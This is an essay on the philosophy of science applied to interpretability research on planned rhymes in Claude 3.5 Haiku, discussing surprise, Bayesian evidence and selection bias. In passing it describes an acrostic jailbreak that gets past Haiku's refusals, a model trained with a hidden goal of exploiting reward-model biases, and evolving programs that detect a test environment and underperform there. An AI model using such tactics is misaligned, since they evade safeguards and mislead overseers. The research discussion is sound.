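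The most direct support for the original finding comes from another Claude model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents a tool that turns a model's internal state into readable text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to find the "rabbit" plan in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the text for the newline also included "habit" as a fallback. This test used a different model and tool and could have failed, but it used the same couplet, which had been public for more than a year when the paper came out. A new couplet would have been a better test, because Opus 4.6 could have remembered the ending of this one if it saw discussions of it in training.

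### Where models do improvise

The original expectation turns out to be right for some models, though not for the one the team was studying.

| Model | Evidence from couplets | Does it improvise? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Sound and theme meet at the last word of the carrot couplet, and the newline has no effect | Yes, on that couplet |
| Qwen-3, up to 14B | Retrieves the sound near the end of the line, with occasional planning of short phrases | Mostly |
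| Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B | Take the rhyme from the first line's last word and not from the newline | Unclear |
| Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B | Steering at the newline changes the rhyme and the words before it | Not in the simple sense, though nobody has shown a plan for particular words |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Planned words appear in about half of the poems | No on the carrot couplet, unclear on many others |
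| Claude Opus 4.6 | "Rabbit" appears on the newline of the carrot couplet | Apparently not on that couplet |

The evidence is clearest for Gemma-2-2B, because researchers traced an improvising circuit there. A model that ignores the newline could still plan by storing its plan on the last word of the opening line, so the table leaves the question open for Llama-3.1-70B.

Larger models seem to plan more, but size can't be the whole explanation. The newline matters in Gemma-2-9B and not in Llama-3.1-70B, which has almost eight times as many parameters. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because a model must find a suitable way of working back from the target in each kind of text. It may learn to do this only after exhausting simpler ways to improve its predictions. They also suggest that the type of training matters. In ordinary next-token training, the model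 always continues from the correct text, even if it would have produced a bad word itself. Reinforcement learning can make a model continue from its own words, so it can miss the rhyme if it prepares the line badly. If they are right, the guess that a model improvises would be most reliable for small models that have had only next-token training.

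## What the researchers' surprise adds to the evidence

If the strength of evidence doesn't depend on when someone thought of the hypothesis, it shouldn't depend on how anyone felt on seeing the evidence either. Yet the Anthropic researchers often mention their surprise when they describe the rhyme result, and readers can easily take this as a reason to give the result more weight. Surprise might mean the result is especially informative, or it might suggest that the researchers weren't fooling themselves.

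### Why improbable facts often surprise nobody

In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, the philosophers Baras and Na'aman reject what they call the naive view, that people are surprised by what they didn't expect. If a tree had 10,581 leaves, nobody would have predicted that number, but it would be strange to be surprised by it.

The same goes for most of what happens inside a language model. Information theorists measure the surprise in an observation in bits:

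$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 P(\text{observation})$$

An observation with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of information, and one with a probability of one quarter carries 2. About 235 of the transcoder's 30 million features are active on a typical token, so any particular set of that size would carry more than 4,000 bits if all sets were equally likely. The real number is lower because related features tend to be active together, but the exact set on the newline was still extremely improbable. Yet nobody would have been surprised by a set that contained only features for carrots, line breaks and the sound of "grab it".

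Baras and Na'aman argue that a fact is surprising to someone if it is unexpected and matters to them. They give the example of the Robinsons, a Tennessee couple who won $533 million in a lottery at odds of 292 million to one. The couple's friends have reason to be surprised, but strangers don't, because they could expect somebody to win. If Nostradamus had named the winners centuries ago, everyone would have reason to be surprised, because they would have to rethink their beliefs about prophecy.

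How much a fact matters also depends on the alternatives. Someone who holds most of the tickets in a lottery and wins with number 822 shouldn't be surprised by the number, since any of their other tickets would have been just as good. Likewise, few people would have guessed that Haiku's second candidate was "habit", but it matters little whether it was "habit" or another rhyme. It matters much more that Haiku had any end word ready, because this is evidence about how language models write.

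Other philosophers explain surprise purely in terms of beliefs and probabilities. Paul Horwich, for example, suggested that surprising events cast doubt on what people believed about the circumstances. "Rabbit" on the newline did that, so both accounts count it as surprising. But they differ on what outsiders can learn from someone's surprise. On Horwich's account, justified surprise is a sign that some belief is in doubt, while on Baras and Na'aman's it can also come from having a personal stake.

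The psychologist Ruma Falk found that people are more surprised by their own coincidences than by other people's. Some researchers call this an egocentric bias, but Baras and Na’aman reply that it can be reasonable, because people's own coincidences usually matter more to them. The Anthropic researchers had built the tool they used to find the plan, so the result mattered more to them than to most people. When Batson said that it "blew me away", he may have been reacting to how much the result mattered to him as well as to how unlikely planning had seemed, so nobody can work out a probability from the remark.

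### Whether the team was right to be surprised

People are sometimes surprised when they shouldn't be. Baras and Na'aman imagine someone who comes home on their birthday, sees their friends' bicycles outside the building and is still surprised by the party upstairs. Surprise is justified only if the person did not expect the fact and it was reasonable not to expect it.

The evidence published before March 2025 was mixed, so a well-informed person could reasonably not have expected planning, although the LessWrong reader who found the team's view shocking thought, in effect, that the team had overlooked obvious evidence.

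A researcher could be surprised to find planning without having expected improvisation. Baras and Na'aman consider someone who buys half the tickets in a high-stakes lottery and wins. They think a little surprise is appropriate, even though the buyer had no reason to expect to lose. Likewise, a researcher who gave planning a probability of 30%, or even 50%, could be somewhat surprised to find it. The team's surprise is therefore easier to defend than a confident belief in improvisation would have been.

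Finding the rhyme sound stored at the newline would not have been surprising, since even a model that improvises could keep it there. People had less reason to expect two particular words there, or to expect that suppressing one of them would change the line well before the rhyme.

Even justified surprise doesn't show that the surprising thing is real. Suppose a hiker in a distant country meets a stranger who looks identical to a friend from home. The hiker thinks it is the friend and is reasonably surprised. Baras and Na'aman call this surprise warranted, because the evidence supported it, but not fitting, because the hiker didn't meet the friend. If the transcoder had shown a "rabbit" feature that corresponded to nothing in Haiku, the graph would have surprised the researchers just as much.

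It may also seem odd to call the result unlikely at all. Training had fixed Haiku's weights before anyone looked, and the researchers had set the model to output the most probable token at every step. The weights and the prompt therefore determined everything that happened in the original couplet, much as axioms determine a theorem. Baras and Na'aman discuss a mathematical case:

$$\frac{1}{89} = 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 + \dots$$

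The digits 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 begin the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The equation could not have been false, so its probability is 1 in standard probability theory. People can still rightly be surprised by it, because they couldn't be expected to have worked it out already. Similarly, nobody could have worked out Haiku's plan by thinking about its weights. A reader who gives planning a probability of 20% is expressing their own uncertainty, not describing a chance event inside the model.

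### Three readers of the same result

With the error rates assumed earlier (50% of planned lines show planned-word features, and 5% of improvised ones do), finding the features favours planning by 10 to 1. That ratio is the same for every reader who accepts the error rates, because the rates describe how the method performs on each kind of line, whatever anyone believed beforehand. A reader's own beliefs come in only when they multiply the ratio by their starting odds:

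$$\frac{P(\text{planned} \mid \text{found})}{P(\text{improvised} \mid \text{found})} = 10 \times \frac{P(\text{planned})}{P(\text{improvised})}$$

A reader who gives planning 20% starts with odds of 1 to 4 and ends with odds of 10 to 4, or about 71%. To calculate how surprising the finding is for this reader, add the chance of finding features in a planned line to the chance of a false alarm:

$$0.20 \times 0.50 + 0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.14$$

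An observation with a probability of 14% carries about 2.8 bits. The same calculation for two more readers gives:

| Probability of planning beforehand | Chance of finding the features | Surprise | Probability of planning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 2.8 bits | 71% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 1.9 bits | 91% |
| 90% | 45.5% | 1.1 bits | 99% |

The most surprised reader's estimate rises the most, by 51 percentage points, but that reader is still the least sure that the line was planned. The reader who expected the result moves by only 9 points and ends up nearly certain. So researchers who say a result astonished them may well be less confident in it than colleagues who weren't surprised.

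More surprise doesn't always mean a bigger change of mind, either. A reader who gave planning a 1% probability would get about 4.2 bits of surprise from the finding, more than any of the other three. But this reader would raise that probability to only 9%, and would still think the features were probably a false alarm.

The team's surprise could even count slightly against planning. The researchers know a lot about language models, so if they leaned towards improvisation, they may have had good reasons that other people lack. Suppose someone who gave planning a 50% chance hears about the team's guess and drops to 40% before considering the features. After considering them, this reader ends at 87% instead of 91%.

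### Looking for one thing and finding another

A better argument for giving the surprise some weight is that people tend to find what they look for. These researchers were looking for improvisation and found planning, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation of their result than if they had set out to find planning.

Expectations affect what people record in experiments. In 1963 the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave students ordinary laboratory rats to test in a maze. They told some students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and others that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The students who believed they had the better rats reported better performance.

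Researchers can make similar mistakes when they trace a circuit. According to Anthropic, it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits the method reveals, even for a prompt of only tens of words. In that time, researchers make many decisions about what features mean and which ones belong together.

Expectations also affect what researchers double-check. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron slightly too low. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, later measurements rose gradually instead of jumping to the right value. He attributed this to physicists looking harder for errors when their number was well above Millikan's than when it was close to his.

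Experimental economists also scrutinize unexpected results more closely than expected ones. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, describes how they respond when participants behave in a way that theory doesn't predict, for example by cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. They first suspect that the experiment itself is producing the behaviour, and try new designs to eliminate it. They accept it as real only if it persists through many repetitions and variations. Anthropic's researchers had reacted similarly to their features for the word "the", which they first took for a sign of a bug.

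If this is typical, an unexpected result has usually passed more checks before publication than an expected one. There is no record, though, that the team checked the rhyme result more carefully because it was unexpected. The steering experiments were a demanding check, but the team also used steering in its other case studies.

The argument from bias is compatible with the point that the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on a reader's beliefs. The *researchers'* beliefs can affect the ratio, because they can change how often researchers report a plan that isn't there. The assumed false-alarm rate of 5% has to cover human mistakes as well as faults in the tool. Suppose that a team strongly committed to improvisation would raise a false alarm only 2% of the time. The ratio would then be

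$$\frac{0.50}{0.02} = 25$$

and a reader who started at 50% would end at 96% instead of 91%. The same commitment might also lead the team to overlook some real plans. If it found only 40% of them, the ratio would fall to 20 to 1, and the reader would end at 95%.

The team probably wasn't so committed. Apart from one sentence in Anthropic's post, its statements suggest a moderately held guess, which gives little protection against false alarms. If the guess reduced the false alarm rate only from 5% to 4%, the ratio would be 12.5 to 1, and the reader would end at 93%, 2 percentage points higher than if the team had held no view.

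The researchers may also have hoped to find that Haiku plans its rhymes, even if they expected it to improvise. Planning was a more striking discovery than improvisation would have been, and a better advertisement for a new tool, even apart from any rewards for publishing surprises.

The researchers' original expectation also could keep them from seeing planning that wasn't there only until they began to suspect it. Once someone had seen "rabbit" on the newline, they had an exciting possibility to pursue, and they did much of the remaining work with it in mind. Their expectation makes it less likely that they imagined the first "rabbit" feature, but it gives much less reassurance about how they interpreted the comparison features behind "like", which they probably examined later.

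Bias also has the most influence where evidence is ambiguous, and the best evidence for planning is not very ambiguous. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. Seeing that change didn't require interpreting a feature, so a team that badly wanted to find planning would have read the same word. The team's expectation therefore adds almost nothing to the steering evidence and adds most to the evidence from the graph.

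### Whether the result was surprising or confounding

Surprise can also be valuable as a sign that existing theory needs to change. Morgan distinguishes results that merely surprise from results that confound, which existing theory can't explain.

Morgan argues that a mathematical model in economics can surprise economists but not confound them. The economist who built the model chose its assumptions, so it should always be possible to trace an unexpected result back to those assumptions. People in an experiment can also confound, because they have some freedom to act in ways the experimenter didn't plan for.

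In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin published the results of classroom experiments in which participants bargained as buyers and sellers, each with a price limit written on a card. They made more sales, at a lower average price, than standard theory predicted, and Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. He couldn't have learned this if the rules had forced everyone to trade at the predicted price.

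Haiku resembles Morgan's models in that Anthropic built it and can inspect its every weight. But nobody wrote a strategy for rhyming into it. According to Anthropic's post, models learn their own strategies in training, and these "arrive inscrutable to us". In VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, Batson described the inside of a model as "just a bunch of numbers". Tracing "rabbit" back to those numbers doesn't lead to anything the builders decided. In this respect, Haiku is more like one of Chamberlin's bargainers than like an economist's equations.

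Morgan also thinks that experiments support stronger conclusions than models do, because an experiment works on part of the real world, while a model only represents it. The rhyme study used both. The attribution graph describes a replacement model that imitates Haiku, whereas steering changes Haiku itself. Morgan's view is therefore another reason to rely more on the steering.

*Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* (Parke, 2014) disputes the idea that builders can't be deeply surprised by what they build. In one of Parke's examples, researchers set up a whole system of self-copying computer programs and wanted to stop the population from adapting. They tested each new mutant in a separate environment and killed any that had improved. They didn't foresee that the population would evolve programs that detected the test environment and performed worse there, which let it keep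 adapting.

Parke suggests asking where a surprise comes from. Some surprises come from unexpected behaviour that emerges during a study, and others from hidden mechanisms that were there all along, such as the genes that Barbara McClintock found could move from one place on a chromosome to another. Haiku's plan was a hidden mechanism. The couplet was ordinary verse, and reading it would not have shown how the model produced it.

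So a trained network could confound its builders, but whether Haiku's plan did so depends on which theory it was supposed to contradict. French and Murphy (2021) make this criticism of Morgan's distinction in *The Value of Surprise in Science*. They give the example of Einstein's equation $E = mc^2$, which can't confound special relativity, because Einstein derived it from that theory, but was far more disruptive to the electromagnetic physics of the time. Physicists already knew of a similar relation between mass and energy in electromagnetism, but Einstein derived his equation from new principles about space and time.

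According to one simple theory, next-token training gives a model only what it needs to predict the next token. That theory can't explain why "rabbit" was ready before the couplet's second line began. But researchers already knew about pre-caching, and a theory that includes it can easily explain the plan, even though few people would have used it to predict one. The rhyme result was therefore surprising, but it contradicted only the simple theory, and nobody had to revise the account of how a transformer works or how developers train it.

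A surprise of this milder kind can still have scientific value. French and Murphy point out that Einstein's paper was only three pages long, and people could follow every step and still be surprised by what it connected. They were answering Wittgenstein, who wrote that someone who is surprised by the result of a proof hasn't understood it yet. In Haiku's case, a person could check every multiplication behind "rabbit" and not even notice that the model had a plan.

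A more useful category for the rhyme result is productive surprise, which Currie (2017) describes in *The Argument from Surprise* as a virtue of scientific investigations. A result doesn't have to be inexplicable to qualify. An investigation can produce this kind of surprise when its results can conflict with researchers' expectations and those expectations cover a wide range of subjects. Currie thinks the surprise can come from new observations or from combining things people already know.

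How well the rhyme study fits depends on whether the mistaken expectation was only about poetry, as in the LessWrong reply, or about language models in general, as Ameisen described. A result that conflicts with the broader expectation gives researchers many more things to investigate.

French and Murphy suggest that a surprising consequence can be a sign that a theory will lead to further discoveries. The physicist Lise Meitner heard Einstein derive E = mc² in a 1909 lecture and remembered decades later how "overwhelmingly new and surprising" it had been. She and Otto Frisch used the equation to explain nuclear fission.

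The rhyme result has led to further research on a smaller scale. In the following year or so, researchers looked for planned rhymes in more than 20 other models, and several teams reused the carrot couplet. The couplet is now close to what the economist Sugden (2005), in *Experiments as exhibits and experiments as tests*, calls an exhibit, an experimental design that reliably produces a surprising regularity. But it doesn't reliably produce planning across models, since Gemma-2-2B completed the same couplet without planning the rhyme.

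That failure was useful because it helped researchers see where planning stops. But a surprising result can lead to good research even if people misinterpret it. Parke values surprise in exploratory work but denies that surprise alone justifies conclusions. In a strict test of a hypothesis, researchers use controls partly to remove sources of surprise, so that as little as possible besides the hypothesis can explain what they see.

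## Exploratory discovery and the selection of surprising results

Researchers can remove sources of surprise only if they know what they are testing. The Anthropic team had a guess about the couplet, but it had built its tool for cases where nobody has a good guess, and it followed up whatever looked interesting. This approach is good for finding striking results, so it is important to know how the team chose which ones to publish.

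### Experiments without a theory to test

Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, gave the name "exploratory experimentation" to experiments that are not driven by a specific theory. Scientists typically do them when they have no theory of a subject, or lack even the concepts to describe it. Steinle thinks that scientists doing theory-driven experiments, by contrast, usually have quite specific expectations about the possible outcomes.

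The carrot couplet falls somewhere between the two. The researchers expected a particular circuit, as people do in theory-driven work. But they hadn't designed their tool to look for that circuit, and it would have produced the same graph even if they had expected something else.

Feest and Devezer (2025) argue in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)* that exploration doesn't have to be free of theory. Someone who searches an unfamiliar place for food needs some idea of how food looks and smells, but can still discover an unknown kind. They consider research exploratory if it varies conditions systematically and if it's still unclear how far existing concepts apply. The rhyme study met both criteria to some extent. The researchers steered at one token after another and tried 25 more poems, and it was unclear whether "planning", a word for something people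 do, described anything inside a language model.

Feest and Devezer also want scientists to search an unknown area thoroughly instead of picking out whatever looks interesting, and to report ordinary and negative results. They point out that nobody would send a team to the Arctic without a plan and supplies. The Anthropic researchers partly met this standard by disclosing that only about half of their poems showed planned words, but they didn't describe the other half, so readers can't tell whether those poems have something in common.

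### Röntgen's glowing screen

The physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while experimenting with cathode rays, which are streams of electrons in a glass tube. A chemically coated screen some distance away began to glow, even though he had shielded the tube and the screen should have stayed dark. Over the next seven weeks he found that whatever caused the glow travelled in straight lines from the tube, cast shadows and didn't bend in a magnetic field.

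The historian Thomas Kuhn discussed this case in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his 1962 book on scientific revolutions. Kuhn argued that discovery "commences with the awareness of anomaly", when scientists recognise that an observation contradicts what their shared framework, or paradigm, led them to expect. They then explore the anomaly, and the discovery is complete only when they have adjusted their theory so that the odd result is expected. LitCharts' *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, a study guide to the book, notes that others had seen the glow before Röntgen and ignored it. His training had taught him what a cathode-ray tube should do, so he knew that the glow was strange.

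Röntgen therefore needed an expectation to make his discovery, but he wasn't testing it. Physicists who used cathode-ray tubes took for granted that the tubes gave off no unknown rays, and he hadn't set up the screen to check. Earlier work hadn't put this assumption to a severe test in Mayo's sense either. Physicists had run the tubes for years without discovering X-rays, so their procedures were evidently poor at exposing the mistake.

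The rhyme study was closer to a test. The researchers had stated their expectation, and they traced "rabbit", the word whose choice improvisation and planning explain differently. They also relied less on their expectation to notice the result. Röntgen could have overlooked the glow, as others had, but the algorithm that prunes an attribution graph keeps whatever most influences the output, whether or not anyone expects it. So a team with no view about rhyme would probably have seen "rabbit" on the newline too.

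Kuhn's account also fits the couplet finding imperfectly because it describes scientists who share a paradigm. Lindsey and colleagues call their field "pre-paradigmatic" and say it is still looking for the right abstractions. Researchers in such a field have few shared expectations for a result to violate. The planned rhyme was an anomaly for the team and others who shared its expectations, but not for the LessWrong reader who had assumed for years that models anticipate their rhymes.

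The sociologist Robert Merton used the word "serendipity" for a related pattern, in which an unanticipated and anomalous observation leads researchers to develop a new theory or extend an old one. Merton thought the observation must also be strategic, meaning that it bears on a more general question. The "rabbit" features bear on whether next-token training produces models that look ahead, which people disagreed about.

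Yaqub (2016) distinguishes four types of serendipity. In one, researchers look for one thing and find another, as Röntgen did. In another, they solve the problem they were working on, but in a way they didn't foresee. The couplet finding is of this type, since the team asked how Haiku chose "rabbit" and found an answer they didn't expect. Yaqub also warns that serendipity doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for basic research or weaken the case for targeted research. Likewise, the team's unexpected discovery came while they were investigating a specific guess, and it doesn't show that it's better to investigate without one.

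### From a surprising fact to a hypothesis

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the step from an anomaly to a possible explanation abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his scheme, which goes roughly like this:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

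In the carrot couplet, C is the activity of "rabbit" and "habit" features on the newline, and A is the planning hypothesis. The conclusion is only a suspicion, because the features would also be expected if Haiku stored likely endings without using them. The researchers then steered the features to test whether Haiku used these endings.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that this scheme can't be how people get new ideas, because the hypothesis, A, already appears in the second step. Someone must think of planning before they can reason that planning would explain the features. Frankfurt considered whether abduction might instead select which hypotheses deserve further study, but he rejected this too, arguing that infinitely many hypotheses could account for any fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that only a handful of them might explain the fact satisfactorily.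 More recently, Gerhard Schurz has defended abduction as a search strategy that leads to a promising, testable conjecture in a reasonable time.

Research is exploratory if it looks for patterns without a fixed hypothesis. It's opportunistic if the researchers filter possible next steps by how promising they look. A team that drew 1,000 prompts at random and traced every one would be exploring, but not opportunistically.

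Lindsey and colleagues' work on arithmetic is a good example of opportunism, because they started with plain sums and made a discovery about citations by following up something odd. They had found a feature that helps Haiku add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and they noticed that many of the passages on which it is active contained no sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helped Haiku get the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku's most likely answer became 1998.

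Researchers who keep choosing the most promising lead end up with a collection of striking results. Each result may be correct, but the collection may not be typical of how the model works.

### The argument for bottom-up methods

Lindsey and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that finding the right hypothesis will often be the hardest part of the work. Neural networks learn with little supervision and may develop mechanisms that nobody anticipates. The researchers therefore wanted a tool that could surprise them. They expect the right hypothesis to become harder to guess as models become more capable.

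Part of their argument is about time. If researchers have to make $g$ guesses before they hit on the right one, and each guess takes time $t$ to test, the total is

$$g \times t$$

so a hard guess and a slow test make each other worse. Twenty guesses at three days each would take 60 days. Testing for planned rhymes with simpler tools, for instance, might mean collecting many poems by the model and training classifiers to predict the last word of a line from the model's internal state before the line begins. With attribution graphs, most of the cost comes at the start, when researchers train the transcoder. After that, a practised researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanisms of a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in an hour or two, provided that the method works on that prompt.

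They also argue that people who look for one mechanism and find it may not look for others. When Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained both a route through Texas and a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "Austin". A researcher who had tested only for the route through Texas would have found it and could easily have missed the shortcut.

The tool still depends on some assumptions. The transcoder's penalty on active features suits a model whose activity divides into a small number of meaningful parts. If Haiku prepared for a rhyme by making thousands of tiny adjustments, as the 2023 essay's account of "you"-ish lines might suggest, the transcoder would be poorly suited to showing this. It can much more easily reveal a plan that consists of a few features for one word.

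Lindsey and colleagues accept the objection that simpler methods, such as linear probes, can test a hypothesis once someone has it. They call hypothesis-driven methods complementary to their own.

The reply is especially strong for rhyme, because planning was easy to think of. The 2023 essay had already considered it, and some readers found it obvious. Ma and Rui, and Maar and colleagues, later looked for planned rhymes without transcoders, so researchers could have run similar experiments in 2024 if they had thought it worthwhile.

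Lindsey and colleagues say that the path from "rabbit" through comparison features to "like" would not have been obvious even to someone who expected Haiku to plan. They don't claim the same about the plan's position on the newline, since a computer can try every token and every layer. So the couplet supports the case for bottom-up methods mainly through the details of how the model plans. People with a guess and an ordinary probe could have found the headline result, that the model had its rhyme ready early, but no one looked seriously at a model of this kind until a graph prompted them to.

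### Which results reached the paper

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published examples are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools.

The method does badly on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, on long chains of reasoning and on obscure subjects. It also needs one crucial token to trace back from, which many answers don't have. A couplet is nearly ideal because it's short and its last word is the crucial token. The team could therefore succeed with rhyme more often than with other writing, even if Haiku plans just as much when it writes an essay or a letter.

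Since the researchers wanted to be surprised, they might have favoured surprising cases. The paper contains ten case studies, and Lindsey and colleagues report enough about their expectations for a rough count of how many surprised them.

| Case study | What they expected | What they didn't expect, or might have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | The word "capital" would matter | A separate step that prepares the model to name a capital |
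| Rhyming couplets | Improvisation | Planned words |
| Opposites in three languages | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
| Addition | Nothing specific | The overall method, and its use far beyond sums |
| Medical diagnosis | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
| Invented facts about people | Famous names would suppress "unknown name" features | General features for having a known answer |
| Refusing harmful requests | Nothing stated | Separate features for harmful requests and for refusals |
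| A trick that gets past refusals | Once the model starts to comply, it tends to continue | The start of a new sentence helps it to refuse |
| Misleading written reasoning | "A clear guess", which they don't spell out | Nothing stated |
| A model with a hidden goal | The goal would be active only where relevant | It is active in every dialogue |

The main mechanism surprised the researchers in three of the ten cases: rhyme, addition and the hidden goal. In four others, they had the broad idea or stated no view, but hadn't guessed the details or might have overlooked them. They report no surprise in the remaining three, so they didn't publish only surprising results. But three out of ten can't be used as the rate at which Haiku surprises researchers, because the ten cases come from a larger set of prompts, and the paper doesn't give its size.

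Lindsey and colleagues' expectation about the hidden goal failed, as did the one about rhyme. Other researchers had trained a version of Haiku to exploit known biases in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. Lindsey and colleagues assumed that this version would represent those biases only when they were relevant. But a feature for the biases was active in all 100 short messages they tried in the format of a conversation with an assistant, and in only one of the same messages without that format. The expectation was specific enough for a simple count to contradict it, and the messages without the format served as a control. The rhyme study has no comparable set of lines that the researchers knew Haiku had improvised.

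In another case study, the same model does something close to improvising. The prompt gets past Haiku's refusals by hiding a dangerous word in the first letters of four harmless ones and telling the model to put the letters together. When the researchers looked into why Haiku wrote the word instead of refusing, they found that separate features each promoted one or two of the letters, and that nothing in the graph combined these into the whole word. Haiku apparently didn't represent the word until it had written it. Spelling out initials is a different task from rhyming, but this result shows that the team's tool doesn't make everything Haiku writes look planned. It also gives reason not to assume that the couplet is typical of the model.

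Lindsey and colleagues are careful about this in their limitations section, where they say that planning in poems is probably more widespread but that they don't intend to claim so. They are less careful in their introduction, where they write that the model identifies possible rhymes "before beginning to write each line". They can't know that if half of their poems showed no planned words.

Selection can also create false discoveries. Suppose, as before, that the graph of an improvised line wrongly suggests planning 5% of the time. A team that traces 20 improvised lines then has a good chance of seeing at least one false plan:

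$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If the team published only that line, readers would see a convincing graph and no sign of the other 19. Steering reduces the danger. If only one false plan in 20 survived steering, and its survival had nothing to do with what caused the mistake in the graph, the chance would fall to

$$1 - (1 - 0.05 \times 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.05$$

This protection depends on choosing the case before seeing how well the steering works, which the researchers say they tried to do. A lucky find is also less of a worry for rhyme because the team saw planned words in about half of its poems, ten times as often as a 5% false-alarm rate would produce.

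Selection also affected the couplet itself, because the line about the starving rabbit comes from always taking the most probable token. When Lindsey and colleagues sampled 500 second lines at random instead, only 22% ended in "rabbit", while 34% ended in "habit" and 34% in "it", as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it". They describe no planned-word feature for "it", so their account of planning doesn't cover the ending of about a third of the lines.

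In the same samples, suppressing the "rabbit" feature did not make "habit" a more common ending. "Rabbit" fell from 22% to 2%, which is strong evidence that the feature matters, but "habit" also fell, from 34% to 26%, while "it" rose to 44%. The well-known replacement, "His hunger was a powerful habit", comes from an experiment in which the line already began with "His hunger was". When the line was fixed as far as "starving", suppressing "rabbit" raised the probability of "habit" from 19% to 95%. The swap is therefore real, but it is much cleaner when Haiku has already started the line, as in the published example, than when it can write any line it likes.

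### Telling the result as a surprise

In 1971 the sociologist Murray Davis argued that people find a theory interesting when it denies something they had assumed. They call it obvious if it confirms their assumptions and absurd if it denies too many. Davis thought interesting theories typically claim that what seems to be one way is really another. The rhyme result fits this pattern very well, because a language model that seems to make up its lines one word at a time really plans how they will end.

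A claim that contradicts an assumption is less interesting to readers who never held it, so writers have a reason to supply the assumption. Just before Lindsey and colleagues present their evidence of planning, they tell readers that one might expect pure improvisation. They may sincerely have expected this themselves, but stating an expectation can also make a result more interesting.

In their discussion of unexpected results, Lindsey and colleagues write that they began "looking for evidence of the improvisation strategy" and didn't conjecture that they would find planning features until they saw them. This account is closer than the rest of the paper to the claim in Anthropic's post that the team had set out to show that the model doesn't plan. The claim therefore has some support outside the post, although people can look for evidence of something without being determined to prove it.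 The account fits less easily with the LessWrong reply, according to which the team had been considering several explanations. Perhaps some members had considered planning possible without expecting to see it in the graph.

The researchers could have hidden all this by writing that they hypothesised planning, traced a couplet and confirmed their prediction. Psychologists call it HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known, when researchers present a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as if they had held it all along. Feest and Devezer note that recent philosophical work has made the case against HARKing look less clear-cut, and they hold that data can confirm a hypothesis whether or not anyone registered the analysis beforehand. In the rhyme study, HARKing wouldn't have changed the graph or the steering results, but readers would have credited the team with a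 successful prediction and wouldn't have known which parts of the explanation the team had fitted to the graph.

Evans, Petroff and King (2026), in *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, raise a different objection to HARKing, that it "erases surprise". They think most papers are too cautious and present their results as what everyone expected. They want authors to state what a particular audience believes, show how the evidence departs from that belief and explain what the audience should now think. They call this abductive framing, after Peirce. By this standard, Lindsey and colleagues presented the rhyme result well, because they stated their expectation, described the circuit it implied and then showed that the model used a different one.

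Evans and colleagues cite a 2017 study of crowds to argue that surprise is more than rhetoric. People in the study answered questions that most get wrong, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and predicted how others would answer. The study's method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 40% say no, but people predict on average that only 25% will. The method then picks "no", which is correct, even though 60% said yes. It works because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others don't.

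This is weak support for surprising papers in general. The crowd finds the right answer because some members already know it, and their knowledge affects their predictions of how everyone else will answer. A new result that surprises its readers doesn't have this support. Nobody polled researchers this way about Haiku's rhymes before March 2025, and it isn't clear that anyone knew enough for the method to work.

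Evans and colleagues also report that the most surprising papers are about five times as likely to be very highly cited. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, and Davis would have predicted that surprising papers get more attention whether or not their claims are true. The prospect of more citations also gives researchers a motive to look for surprises and to exaggerate them.

They anticipate the worry that researchers might select findings for being surprising, and then choose an audience that is easy to surprise. They answer that authors should claim only as much surprise as the evidence supports. They consider a surprising result from one small study to be hype, but count one supported by independent methods, varied data and separate research groups among the most valuable things in science.

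Applied to rhyme, this rule allows a strong claim about the carrot couplet, because the graph and the steering results agree and a different tool revealed the same plan in a later Claude model. Claims about language models in general should be weaker, since research on other models has given mixed results. The rule helps less with selection. Even if the evidence for each of the ten case studies is excellent, together they could still give a misleading picture of Haiku, because three-quarters of the prompts gave no satisfying insight.

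Psychology offers some evidence about the risk of rewarding surprising results. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to replicate 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. More surprising results were less likely to replicate, though the correlation was modest (about −0.24). In 2018 another group reported repeating 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, of which 13 replicated. Researchers who bet on the outcomes beforehand predicted them well, so informed doubts about a result were worth taking seriously.

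These numbers don't apply directly to the couplet. Many of the psychology studies measured small effects in small groups of people, so chance could easily produce a result that later failed to replicate. Chance plays little part in the experiments on the couplet. If the rhyme result misleads anyone, it will more likely be because they took one well-chosen couplet to show how Haiku, or every language model, writes verse.

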